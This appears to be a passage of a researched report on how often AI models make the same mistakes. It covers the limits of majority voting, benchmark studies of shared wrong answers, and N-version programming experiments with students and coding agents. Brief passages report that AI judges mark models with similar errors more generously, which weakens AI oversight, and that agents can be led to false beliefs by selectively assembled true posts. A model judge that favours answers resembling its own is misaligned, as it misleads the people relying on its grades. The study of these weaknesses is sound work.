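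Kohli found a similar weakness in real judges. When all nine agreed, their verdict matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. A unanimous verdict from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time.

More agreement should sometimes lower a person's confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But for 1% of pots, the maker added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

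The chance that the pot is British is about 95% after five positive results in a row, but only about 62% after twenty. An ordinary British pot would have tested negative about six times in twenty, so twenty positives in a row suggest that the maker added the element. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant whom all its judges condemned.

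Unanimity can be suspicious when a panel's members would normally disagree. If twenty advisers each get 70% of similar yes-or-no questions right, they should split about 14 to 6. If all twenty say yes, the wording of the question may have led them to that answer. Advisers that are right 99% of the time will usually all agree, so their unanimity is no cause for suspicion.

Sasahara and colleagues suggest that the rate of splits over many questions can help reveal shared errors. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members' errors may be correlated. Easy questions and unequal advisers can also reduce the number of splits, so the comparison has to allow for both.

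### The ceiling on choosing one answer

However cleverly a person chooses among the panel's answers, the choice can't be right if none of the answers is. The *all-wrong rate*, written β, is the share of questions on which every member of the panel is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that it sets a limit on any rule whose output is one member's answer:

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

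On a share β of the questions, every answer the rule could pick is wrong, so its accuracy can be at most 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes and any method of deciding which adviser to trust on which question. A rule that picked a right answer whenever there was one would reach the limit.

A panel can be more accurate than its best member by at most that member's error rate minus β. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, β is 3.1% when ρ is 0.4. The better adviser is right 95% of the time, and no method of choosing between the two can be right more than 96.9% of the time.

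The ceiling doesn't apply to a rule that can return something other than a member's answer. If two advisers estimate 200 and 400 and the truth is 300, their average is right although both are wrong. A model that writes a new answer after reading the panel's could also be right when all the members were wrong. Abstaining avoids some of the panel's errors by leaving those questions unanswered.

For two advisers, the error rates and ρ determine β, since it is simply the rate at which both are wrong. For three or more they don't, and neither does the full list of correlations between pairs. Chen proves this with a small example. Suppose questions come in four equally common types, and advisers A, B and C make their mistakes in one of two patterns:

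| Question type | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each adviser is wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. So ρ is 0 for every pair, and the formula gives three effective votes. But β is 0 in the first pattern and 25% in the second, and someone who looked only at pairs of advisers could not tell which pattern they had.

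The pairs also don't determine how often a majority vote is right. In the first pattern, the majority is right only on type 1, a quarter of the questions, although at least one adviser is right on every question. In the second, the majority is right on three quarters of the questions, the most any rule could achieve for that pattern.

Advisers accurate enough to be useful can have the same problem as those that are wrong half the time. Suppose that every adviser gets the same 2% of questions wrong, and that each errs independently on 8% of the rest. Each is then wrong on about 9.8% of questions, and ρ is only about 0.19. With three advisers β is 2.05%, and adding more cannot bring it below 2%. If all their errors were independent, three advisers would all be wrong on about 0.1% of questions, and nine almost never.

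The only way to learn β for a panel of three or more systems is to give the panel questions with known answers and count how often all its members fail on the same question.

### When more than one answer will do

A question can have one right answer and many wrong ones. The limit for a child's single dose is 300 milligrams, but an adviser could wrongly answer 660, 150 or any other figure. Any disagreement still proves that at least one adviser is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer here than on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong advisers may give different figures.

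Suppose the advisers with error rates of 10% and 5% have a ρ of 0.4, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong figure half the time. False agreement then falls from 3.1% of questions to about 1.6%, and the chance that an agreed answer is wrong falls from 3.4% to 1.7%. The benefit of the extra options depends on what causes the errors. Random arithmetic slips will probably produce different figures, but advisers that all read 44 pounds as 44 kilograms will all reply 660.

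Having more options also lowers the accuracy each adviser needs for a vote to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Christian List and Robert Goodin that shows this. As a panel of independent advisers grows, the probability that its most popular answer is right approaches 100%, as long as each adviser is likelier to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. An adviser that is right 40% of the time and picks each of three wrong answers 20% of the time meets this condition.

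When a question has several acceptable answers, disagreement no longer proves that anyone is wrong. If the question is how much medicine to give, rather than what the limit is, one adviser may say 250 milligrams and another 300, and both may be safe. Agreement doesn't prove that a dose is safe either, since both advisers can recommend the same excessive one. For such questions, β has to be the share on which every member gives an unacceptable answer.

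It may also help to score answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. The encyclopedia describes jury theorems that assign each answer a value, so some mistakes can count more than others. On such a scale, 310 milligrams would be a small error and 660 a serious one, while simply counting matching answers treats both errors the same.

The person can ask whether a particular answer is acceptable, such as whether 250 milligrams exceeds the label's limit for a 20-kilogram child. That question has one right answer, so if two advisers disagree about it, at least one is wrong, though they could also agree and both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel's logic depends on this kind of question, so it can't be used to evaluate advisers that write free prose, only judges that sort such prose into a few categories.

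This works only if "acceptable" has a definite meaning. If the parent asks whether a mild fever needs medicine at all, one adviser may be thinking of the child's comfort and the other of side effects. Their disagreement then shows only that the question didn't specify a standard.

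## How often current systems make the same mistake

Between early 2025 and November 2026, several research groups used benchmark questions with known answers to measure how often AI models get the same question wrong, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Their results range from almost no agreement on wrong answers to a great deal. Much of this variation comes from differences in question format and in what each group counted as a shared mistake.

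### Pairs of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers from hundreds of models to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, the average for 349 models on 12,032 questions was 42%. Chance would have given 12.7%, since most of those questions have ten options.

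The 60% is a share of joint errors, not of all questions. The earlier example assumed a slightly lower share, half, and false agreement there came to about 1.6% of questions.

More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often. On Helm, the rate was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy had the smallest effect, adding 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared base architecture added 8.

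Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Accurate models agree more simply because they are right more often, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built one, called CAPA:

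CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their accuracy were unchanged but their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 percentage points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a CAPA of 0.42.

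Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and the more accurate groups still had more similar errors. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which include nearly any model a person is likely to consult for advice.

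Models also mark each other more generously when they make similar errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

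The obvious remedy is to pair models from different families, or lines of related models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models from five families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true, giving 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. For the main comparison, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true.

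With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The gain was small because a partner from another family was no more accurate than one from the same family. With the first type of probe, among families with more than one model, the product of the two error rates was about 5% of false claims for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Only the part of false agreement due to correlation fell, from 4.9% to 3.8%, so using different families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to choosing a good pair.

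The models' own yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to what a person would see, did much worse than the probes. Two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because they tended to say yes. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that the models said yes only as often as the probes did, the figure fell to 13.3%. The models gave these verdicts without step-by-step reasoning, and some were very small, so leading AI systems should do better. Still, asking two systems "Is this right?" is a risky way to check a claim.

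### When every member of a panel is wrong

Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.39, so the nine together were worth 2.18 independent votes.

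All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item. Each item had two wrong labels, so the judges could all be wrong and still disagree. They were unanimous on 319 items and all right on 290, so they gave the same wrong label on 29. On the other 22, their wrong answers conflicted, so someone comparing them would have had a warning.

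The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of equally accurate judges would have reached about 94% if their errors had overlapped only because some items are harder. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Even when the same judges chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task on which the majority was right 92.7% of the time, the panel was worth only 1.99 effective votes.

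Adding members to a panel cannot raise its all-wrong rate, because a single right answer keeps a question out of the count. Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from small, cheap models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model answered 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%.

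Chen also fitted a statistical model to the overlap between every pair of models. It predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, or about eight. The actual number was higher, which Chen attributes to problems that every model fails at once, a pattern that correlations between pairs can't reveal. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 13 of 298. On difficult programming problems, which Chen marked by running the programs, all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63.

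Questions that every model failed were much more common without multiple-choice options. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of 130 GPQA questions in multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models. All 18 failed on ten of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7% (plausible range 6.2% to 22.0%).

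That figure depends heavily on the marking. Five AI judges compared each written answer with the key and decided by majority vote. Requiring a unanimous vote to count an answer as right would raise the number of joint failures from ten to 19, while requiring only one favourable judge would lower it to three. The smaller panel may also account for some of the change from multiple choice. But the questions without complete results were harder, so leaving them out probably lowered the rate.

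Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that a whole panel shares. If ten models pick independently and at random among four options, at least one of them will be right 94% of the time. The question then isn't counted as one that every model got wrong, but the correct guess doesn't help a person who can't tell which answer is right.

### When every member gives the same wrong answer

Chen counted questions on which every model was wrong, whether or not the wrong answers matched. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, counted the more dangerous case, in which a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. The panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each working alone. The counts below are calculated from Liu's percentages.

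| Questions | Asked | All four agreed | Agreed and wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 60 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 425 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1,233 | 18 or 19 | 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 360 | 27 | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 26 | 6 | 23% |
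| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, multiple choice) | 1,000 | 480 | 143 | 30% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu reports no unanimous errors out of 530 in mathematics. That conflicts with the paper's own percentages, which imply two on MATH-500 alone. The rate on MATH-500 is still very low, and a person who acted only on unanimous answers would get an answer to 85% of its problems.

On GPQA, the panel agreed on only 26 of 198 questions, and six of those unanimous answers, nearly a quarter, were marked wrong. Dividing the six errors by all 198 questions gives 3%, which understates how often the panel was wrong when it agreed. Two of the six were marking mistakes. In one, the panel had answered "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". That leaves four real errors, or 15% of the unanimous answers.

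Liu had good reason to call the method a success. In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the other models' answers determined which one to choose. On AIME 2024, the method chose a correct solution to 17 of the 30 problems, while Qwen's own most frequent answer was correct on 11. No other way of choosing could have done better, because Qwen wrote no correct solutions to the other 13.

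Asking one model repeatedly gives much weaker evidence than asking different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an exercise in which computer science students put each question to OpenAI models 50 times. On GPQA, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 40 times in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. This fits Liu's measurements of ρ, which averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families.

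### What the shared errors have in common

Liu examined the four real errors on GPQA and found a common convention or assumption behind each. In one chemistry question, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, using the usual textbook unit, while the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. In another, the models identified the right compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

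All four models made the same two physics errors. On a question about an absorption line from a distant source, they made the standard association with hydrogen's 21-centimetre line, but the answer in the key was the cold atomic gas between the stars. The last question was about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Every model calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions, while the key gave 3,536. The key's figure is larger by a factor of the square root of two, which suggests a different physical assumption rather than an arithmetic error.

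Four cases are too few to show how common each cause is, but they show why careful work doesn't prevent shared mistakes. Each model could check its calculation and still reach the same wrong answer as the others.

Models also tend to take indirect language literally. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on implied meaning in Indian languages. All four failed on 24.7% of the questions about what a sentence implies, and on 41.7% of those that depended on social conventions. In a multiple-choice part of the test, 59.1% of the wrong answers were the literal reading, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

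Models may make the same mistakes because they share training data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared what models from four developers said about 300 writing systems. The models made nearly the same misjudgements about the same features, which the paper attributes to training on the same web text. That explanation fits the evidence, but the comparison can't rule out other causes, such as similar training methods. A firmer test would change the training data and keep everything else the same.

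Some apparent errors come from ambiguous questions. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people interpret differently, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On the rest, a judge marked wrong may have agreed with a sizeable minority of people. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap in errors, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 clearer pairs.

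For comparison, ten human labels per item were worth about 5.8 independent votes on the full set. This figure may be too high, because Kohli drew the labels at random from the annotators' totals, which removes any habits individual annotators carried across items.

Multiple-choice tests can also make models' errors overlap for reasons unrelated to the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain the similarity between leading models' errors. But a panel that included such a model could look more or less independent than it was.

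### Why the results differ

Kohli's panel did barely better than its best member, while Liu's did much better than a single model, even though the errors of Liu's models were more correlated (ρ = 0.47, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's). Liu's four models were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes, according to the formula for effective votes.

One reason is that ρ doesn't measure whether two wrong answers match. Kohli's judges had only two wrong labels to choose from, so their wrong answers often matched. Wrong answers to competition problems can differ from each other, so two correct answers can outvote two different wrong ones.

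The two researchers also compared their panels with different baselines. Kohli used the best single judge, which a person could identify only with an answer key. Liu used repeated answers from one model, and acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member of a panel when the members are very unequal.

Multiple choice makes it rarer for a whole panel to be wrong, because one of the models may guess right, but it makes identical wrong answers more common. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, yet Liu's four models still agreed on the same wrong one in 14.3% of cases. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and different models seem to pick the same ones.

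Difficulty does not always make agreement less reliable. Liu's panel agreed on only 16 of the 60 AIME problems, but it was right on all 16. The models mostly failed in different ways, so they disagreed on the hard problems instead of agreeing on wrong answers. But 16 answers is a small sample, and an error rate as high as 17% could still have produced no errors.

Chen's and Liu's results for MATH-500 are harder to reconcile. Chen's 67 models included a version of Qwen3-235B, and the best of the 67 solved 83.6% of the 330 problems. In Liu's experiment, Qwen3-235B answered each problem 12 times, and its most frequent answer was right on 95.2% of all 500 problems, or all but 24. Even if those 24 were all among Chen's 330, Qwen's most frequent answer would have been right on 92.7% of Chen's problems.

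In Liu's test, Qwen answered each of the 500 problems 12 times and got all but seven right at least once. It therefore solved at least ten of the 17 problems that all of Chen's models failed. Repeated attempts explain part of this, but differences in the instructions or the marking probably contributed too. Chen's 5.2% may therefore overstate the share of these problems that no model can solve.

Marking errors may also have distorted Liu's GPQA result. Liu describes the questions as multiple choice, but the panel's wrong answers were written answers, and its majority was right on only 36.9% of the questions. If the program that compared the answers failed to match some that had the same meaning but different wording, it would have counted some right answers as wrong and some agreements as conflicts. The 15% error rate among unanimous answers could then be too high or too low.

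### From test questions to advice

Shared errors could be rarer or more common when people ask for advice than on benchmarks. Researchers often choose hard questions because easy ones don't distinguish between models, so these rates may be too high for everyday requests. But benchmark questions have usually had some checking, whereas a worried parent may leave out a unit or misread the label, and a faulty question can lead every system to the same error.

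In the test closest to ordinary advice in these studies, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. Such questions have no definitive answer, so the researchers rated 450 of the résumé and job pairs themselves and measured how far each model's rating was from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

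That number mixes the models' errors with the researchers' errors. If a researcher rated an applicant too harshly, every model that gave a fairer rating would appear too generous, and the models would seem to share an error. The correlation could therefore be high even if the models' mistakes were independent.

Using another model as the answer key hides shared errors. When Kim and colleagues tried this on Helm, the judge model marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated those that were more accurate. A panel tested this way will look most reliable where its members make the same mistakes.

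Many of the models that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and even Chen's newest are from the first half of 2026. More accurate models make fewer errors in total, so the number of shared errors may well have fallen since. But if the trend in both earlier studies has continued, a larger proportion of the remaining errors will be shared between models.

The best test questions for a panel would be like those the person needs to ask, with answers from a reliable source. Ruling out rare errors takes many such questions. If a panel gives no unanimous wrong answers to 100 questions, the true rate of such answers could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative questions with no unanimous wrong answers.

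## Whether using different systems makes their errors independent

Using different systems removes a shared error only if the systems differ in whatever caused it. If three advisers reply 660 milligrams because the parent typed "44" without a unit, replacing one of them with another company's model may not help, but rewording the question will. Someone who assembles a panel can vary at least seven things, each of which could remove a different kind of error:

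| What varies | Shared errors this could remove | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Those that come from one company's training methods | Those in text that every company trains on |
| Model, from one developer | Those peculiar to one version | Those the developer's methods produce in every version |
| Training data | Mistakes and conventions learned from the same texts | Those that a faulty question causes |
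| Evidence supplied | Those that come from one bad source | Faulty reasoning about good sources |
| Wording | Those due to ambiguity or a leading question | Gaps in knowledge |
| Assigned role, such as sceptic | Habits such as agreeing with the user | Gaps in knowledge |
| Programming language, for code | Those tied to one language's features | A wrong method, which works the same way in any language |

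Some causes of shared error are hard for a user to control. Companies rarely describe their training data in detail, and two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a shared base model, training heritage and prompting as reasons several systems may reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

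The best-known test of whether separate work produces independent errors used human programmers rather than AI systems. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs read simulated radar echoes and used 15 geometrical conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

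The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another but let them consult textbooks. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a single set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for an input differed from the reference.

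The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the worst failed on 9,656.

To calculate how many joint failures independence would produce, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate:

chance that two or more fail = 1 − chance that none fails − chance that exactly one fails

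If the programs failed independently, we would expect about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One California program failed on 936 inputs, and one of the Virginia programs also failed on 325 of them.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. The programs also had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to treat one point as the vertex of an angle and check whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out one of these two cases. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and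 the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

The programmers were students and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, which critics could object to. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that errors were not independent on this problem and that calculations assuming independence may therefore overstate reliability, not that voting is useless.

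### Some questions are hard for everyone

People who work separately can still make errors in the same places if some parts of a problem are harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already expressed this idea mathematically. They consider everyone who might write a version of a program and define θ, for each input, as the share of those people whose version would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs, p, is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input.

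Now choose two programs at random. On a given input, the chance that both fail is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Suppose a program fails on a given input with probability θ, which averages p across inputs. If errors were independent, two programs would both fail with probability p². The actual probability is p² plus the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs can therefore fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if their programmers never communicate.

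Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two sets of conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if their results were independent, although neither coin affects the other.

The effect is larger when a few questions are much harder than the rest. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, 5% of advisers err on each of 98 and 60% err on each of the other two. The average adviser is then wrong 6.1% of the time. Two advisers are both wrong on about 0.97% of questions, compared with 0.37% if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of three is wrong 2.0% of the time, which is much better than one adviser but nearly twice the 1.1% expected if errors were independent.

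Adding more advisers cannot bring the vote's error rate much below 2%, because most advisers are wrong on the two hard questions. If no more than half of all advisers are wrong on any one question, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single adviser. If more than half are wrong on some questions, a larger panel can be worse than a smaller one. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best panel has seven members.

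In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on two inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, a majority of five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distributions of difficulty for these examples because nobody had measured real ones.

The theory treats the programs as random draws from one population. If two kinds of adviser find different questions hard, a pair with one of each will fail together less often than the formula predicts. This is the argument for deliberately choosing advisers that differ, rather than relying on separate development to make them differ. But attempts to improve advisers can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where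 debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The study used five coding agents, tools such as Claude Code that let a language model write, run and correct programs. With 23 models and three programming languages, there were 69 attempts. The specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs followed the original design. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

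Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independent errors would have produced about 115 such inputs. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agents.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. Programs in all three languages made this mistake. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a plain geometry error. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, but that affected fewer programs.

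The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible panels of three, with each panel deciding by majority vote:

| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

The errors were far from independent, but voting still reduced the average number of failures by about two thirds. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

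When two of a panel's three programs had the same fault, voting let through nearly every error that fault caused. The published figures imply that the panels with any failures averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419.

### Which differences help most

The repeated experiment used a single task, so it says little about which differences between systems matter most. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They also tried three styles of instruction: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they simulated majority votes and measured:

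share of the possible gain = (accuracy of the vote − average accuracy of its members) / (accuracy if errors were independent − average accuracy of its members)

A value of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as it would with independent errors. For panels of three, the results were:

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
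| Style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped less, and changing the instructions hardly mattered. But even mixed panels achieved less than half of the possible gain. Average accuracy rose from 88% for one program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. Programs failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

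Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a fault. For one problem about connected cells in a grid, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs. Most came from the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the cells were arranged.

These were programming contest problems, and the models did not include the largest ones available. The finding about instructions also covers only code with precise specifications. A parent who adds a missing unit changes the question, which can have a much larger effect than asking for an unconventional answer.

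Translating a question is a stronger form of rewording, but models often still make the same error. *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about partnerships between companies, asked models the same questions in two languages. Three Qwen models gave the same wrong answer in both languages in 21.5% to 26.2% of cases, and Gemma3-12B did so in 38.8%.

Changing the model is therefore the best of these options, but it helps only modestly. The results are even less encouraging for judging claims, where Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced false agreement.

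### Advisers that read the same source

Even AI systems with nothing in common can repeat the same source's mistake. If three of them search the web and find the same page with a misprinted dose, a parent who asks them for the dose will get three matching answers based on one source.

Misleading evidence can have this effect even when every statement in it is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of true posts that together suggested a claim none of them established. In one case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

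Five separate runs of one model read each collection. A majority of the five accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the unsupported claims, depending on the group of models. A judge model given the posts and all five reports still accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. A person who saw five matching reports might take them for corroboration, although the extra runs added no evidence for the claim.

Some of this agreement must come from using the same model five times, and the experiment did not include a panel of different models. But when Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from four families separately, 12 accepted the unsupported claims more than 65% of the time, so different models would probably have agreed often too.

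It helps to count sources instead of advisers. The parent can ask each adviser where its figure comes from, then give one adviser the label and have another search for the manufacturer's instructions. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated reports of it and check that sources are independent. Checking whether any single source directly states the claim also helps. When Hu and colleagues gave models the result of such a check, the models' decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

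When systems are given different evidence, one without the best source may give worse answers. A system that never sees the label has to answer from memory, so it may disagree because it has less information.

### When a weaker adviser makes a panel worse

Choosing the advisers involves the same trade-off between diversity and accuracy. Suppose one adviser is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a person adds two others that are each right 70% of the time. All their errors are independent, so the panel is very diverse.

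The other two advisers now outvote the best adviser when it is right and they are both wrong, which they are 9% of the time. If the best adviser is wrong, they correct it when they are both right, which happens 49% of the time. The majority is therefore right on 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 88.9% of questions, well below the best adviser's 95%.

If the best adviser's accuracy is a and the other two each have accuracy b, the vote beats the best adviser only if:

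b/(1 − b) > √(a/(1 − a))

With a at 95%, b has to be above about 81%. Correlated errors would usually raise that threshold.

Chen found the same problem in real models. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard set of exam questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mixture.

The alternative to asking different models is to ask the best one several times. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, using another model to combine several drafts into one answer. A GPT-4-based judge preferred the combined answer to a reference answer 59.1% of the time when the drafts came from six different models, and 65.7% when all six came from the strongest of those models. The strongest model scored 53.1% alone and the weakest 25.4%, so the mixture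 included some poor drafts.

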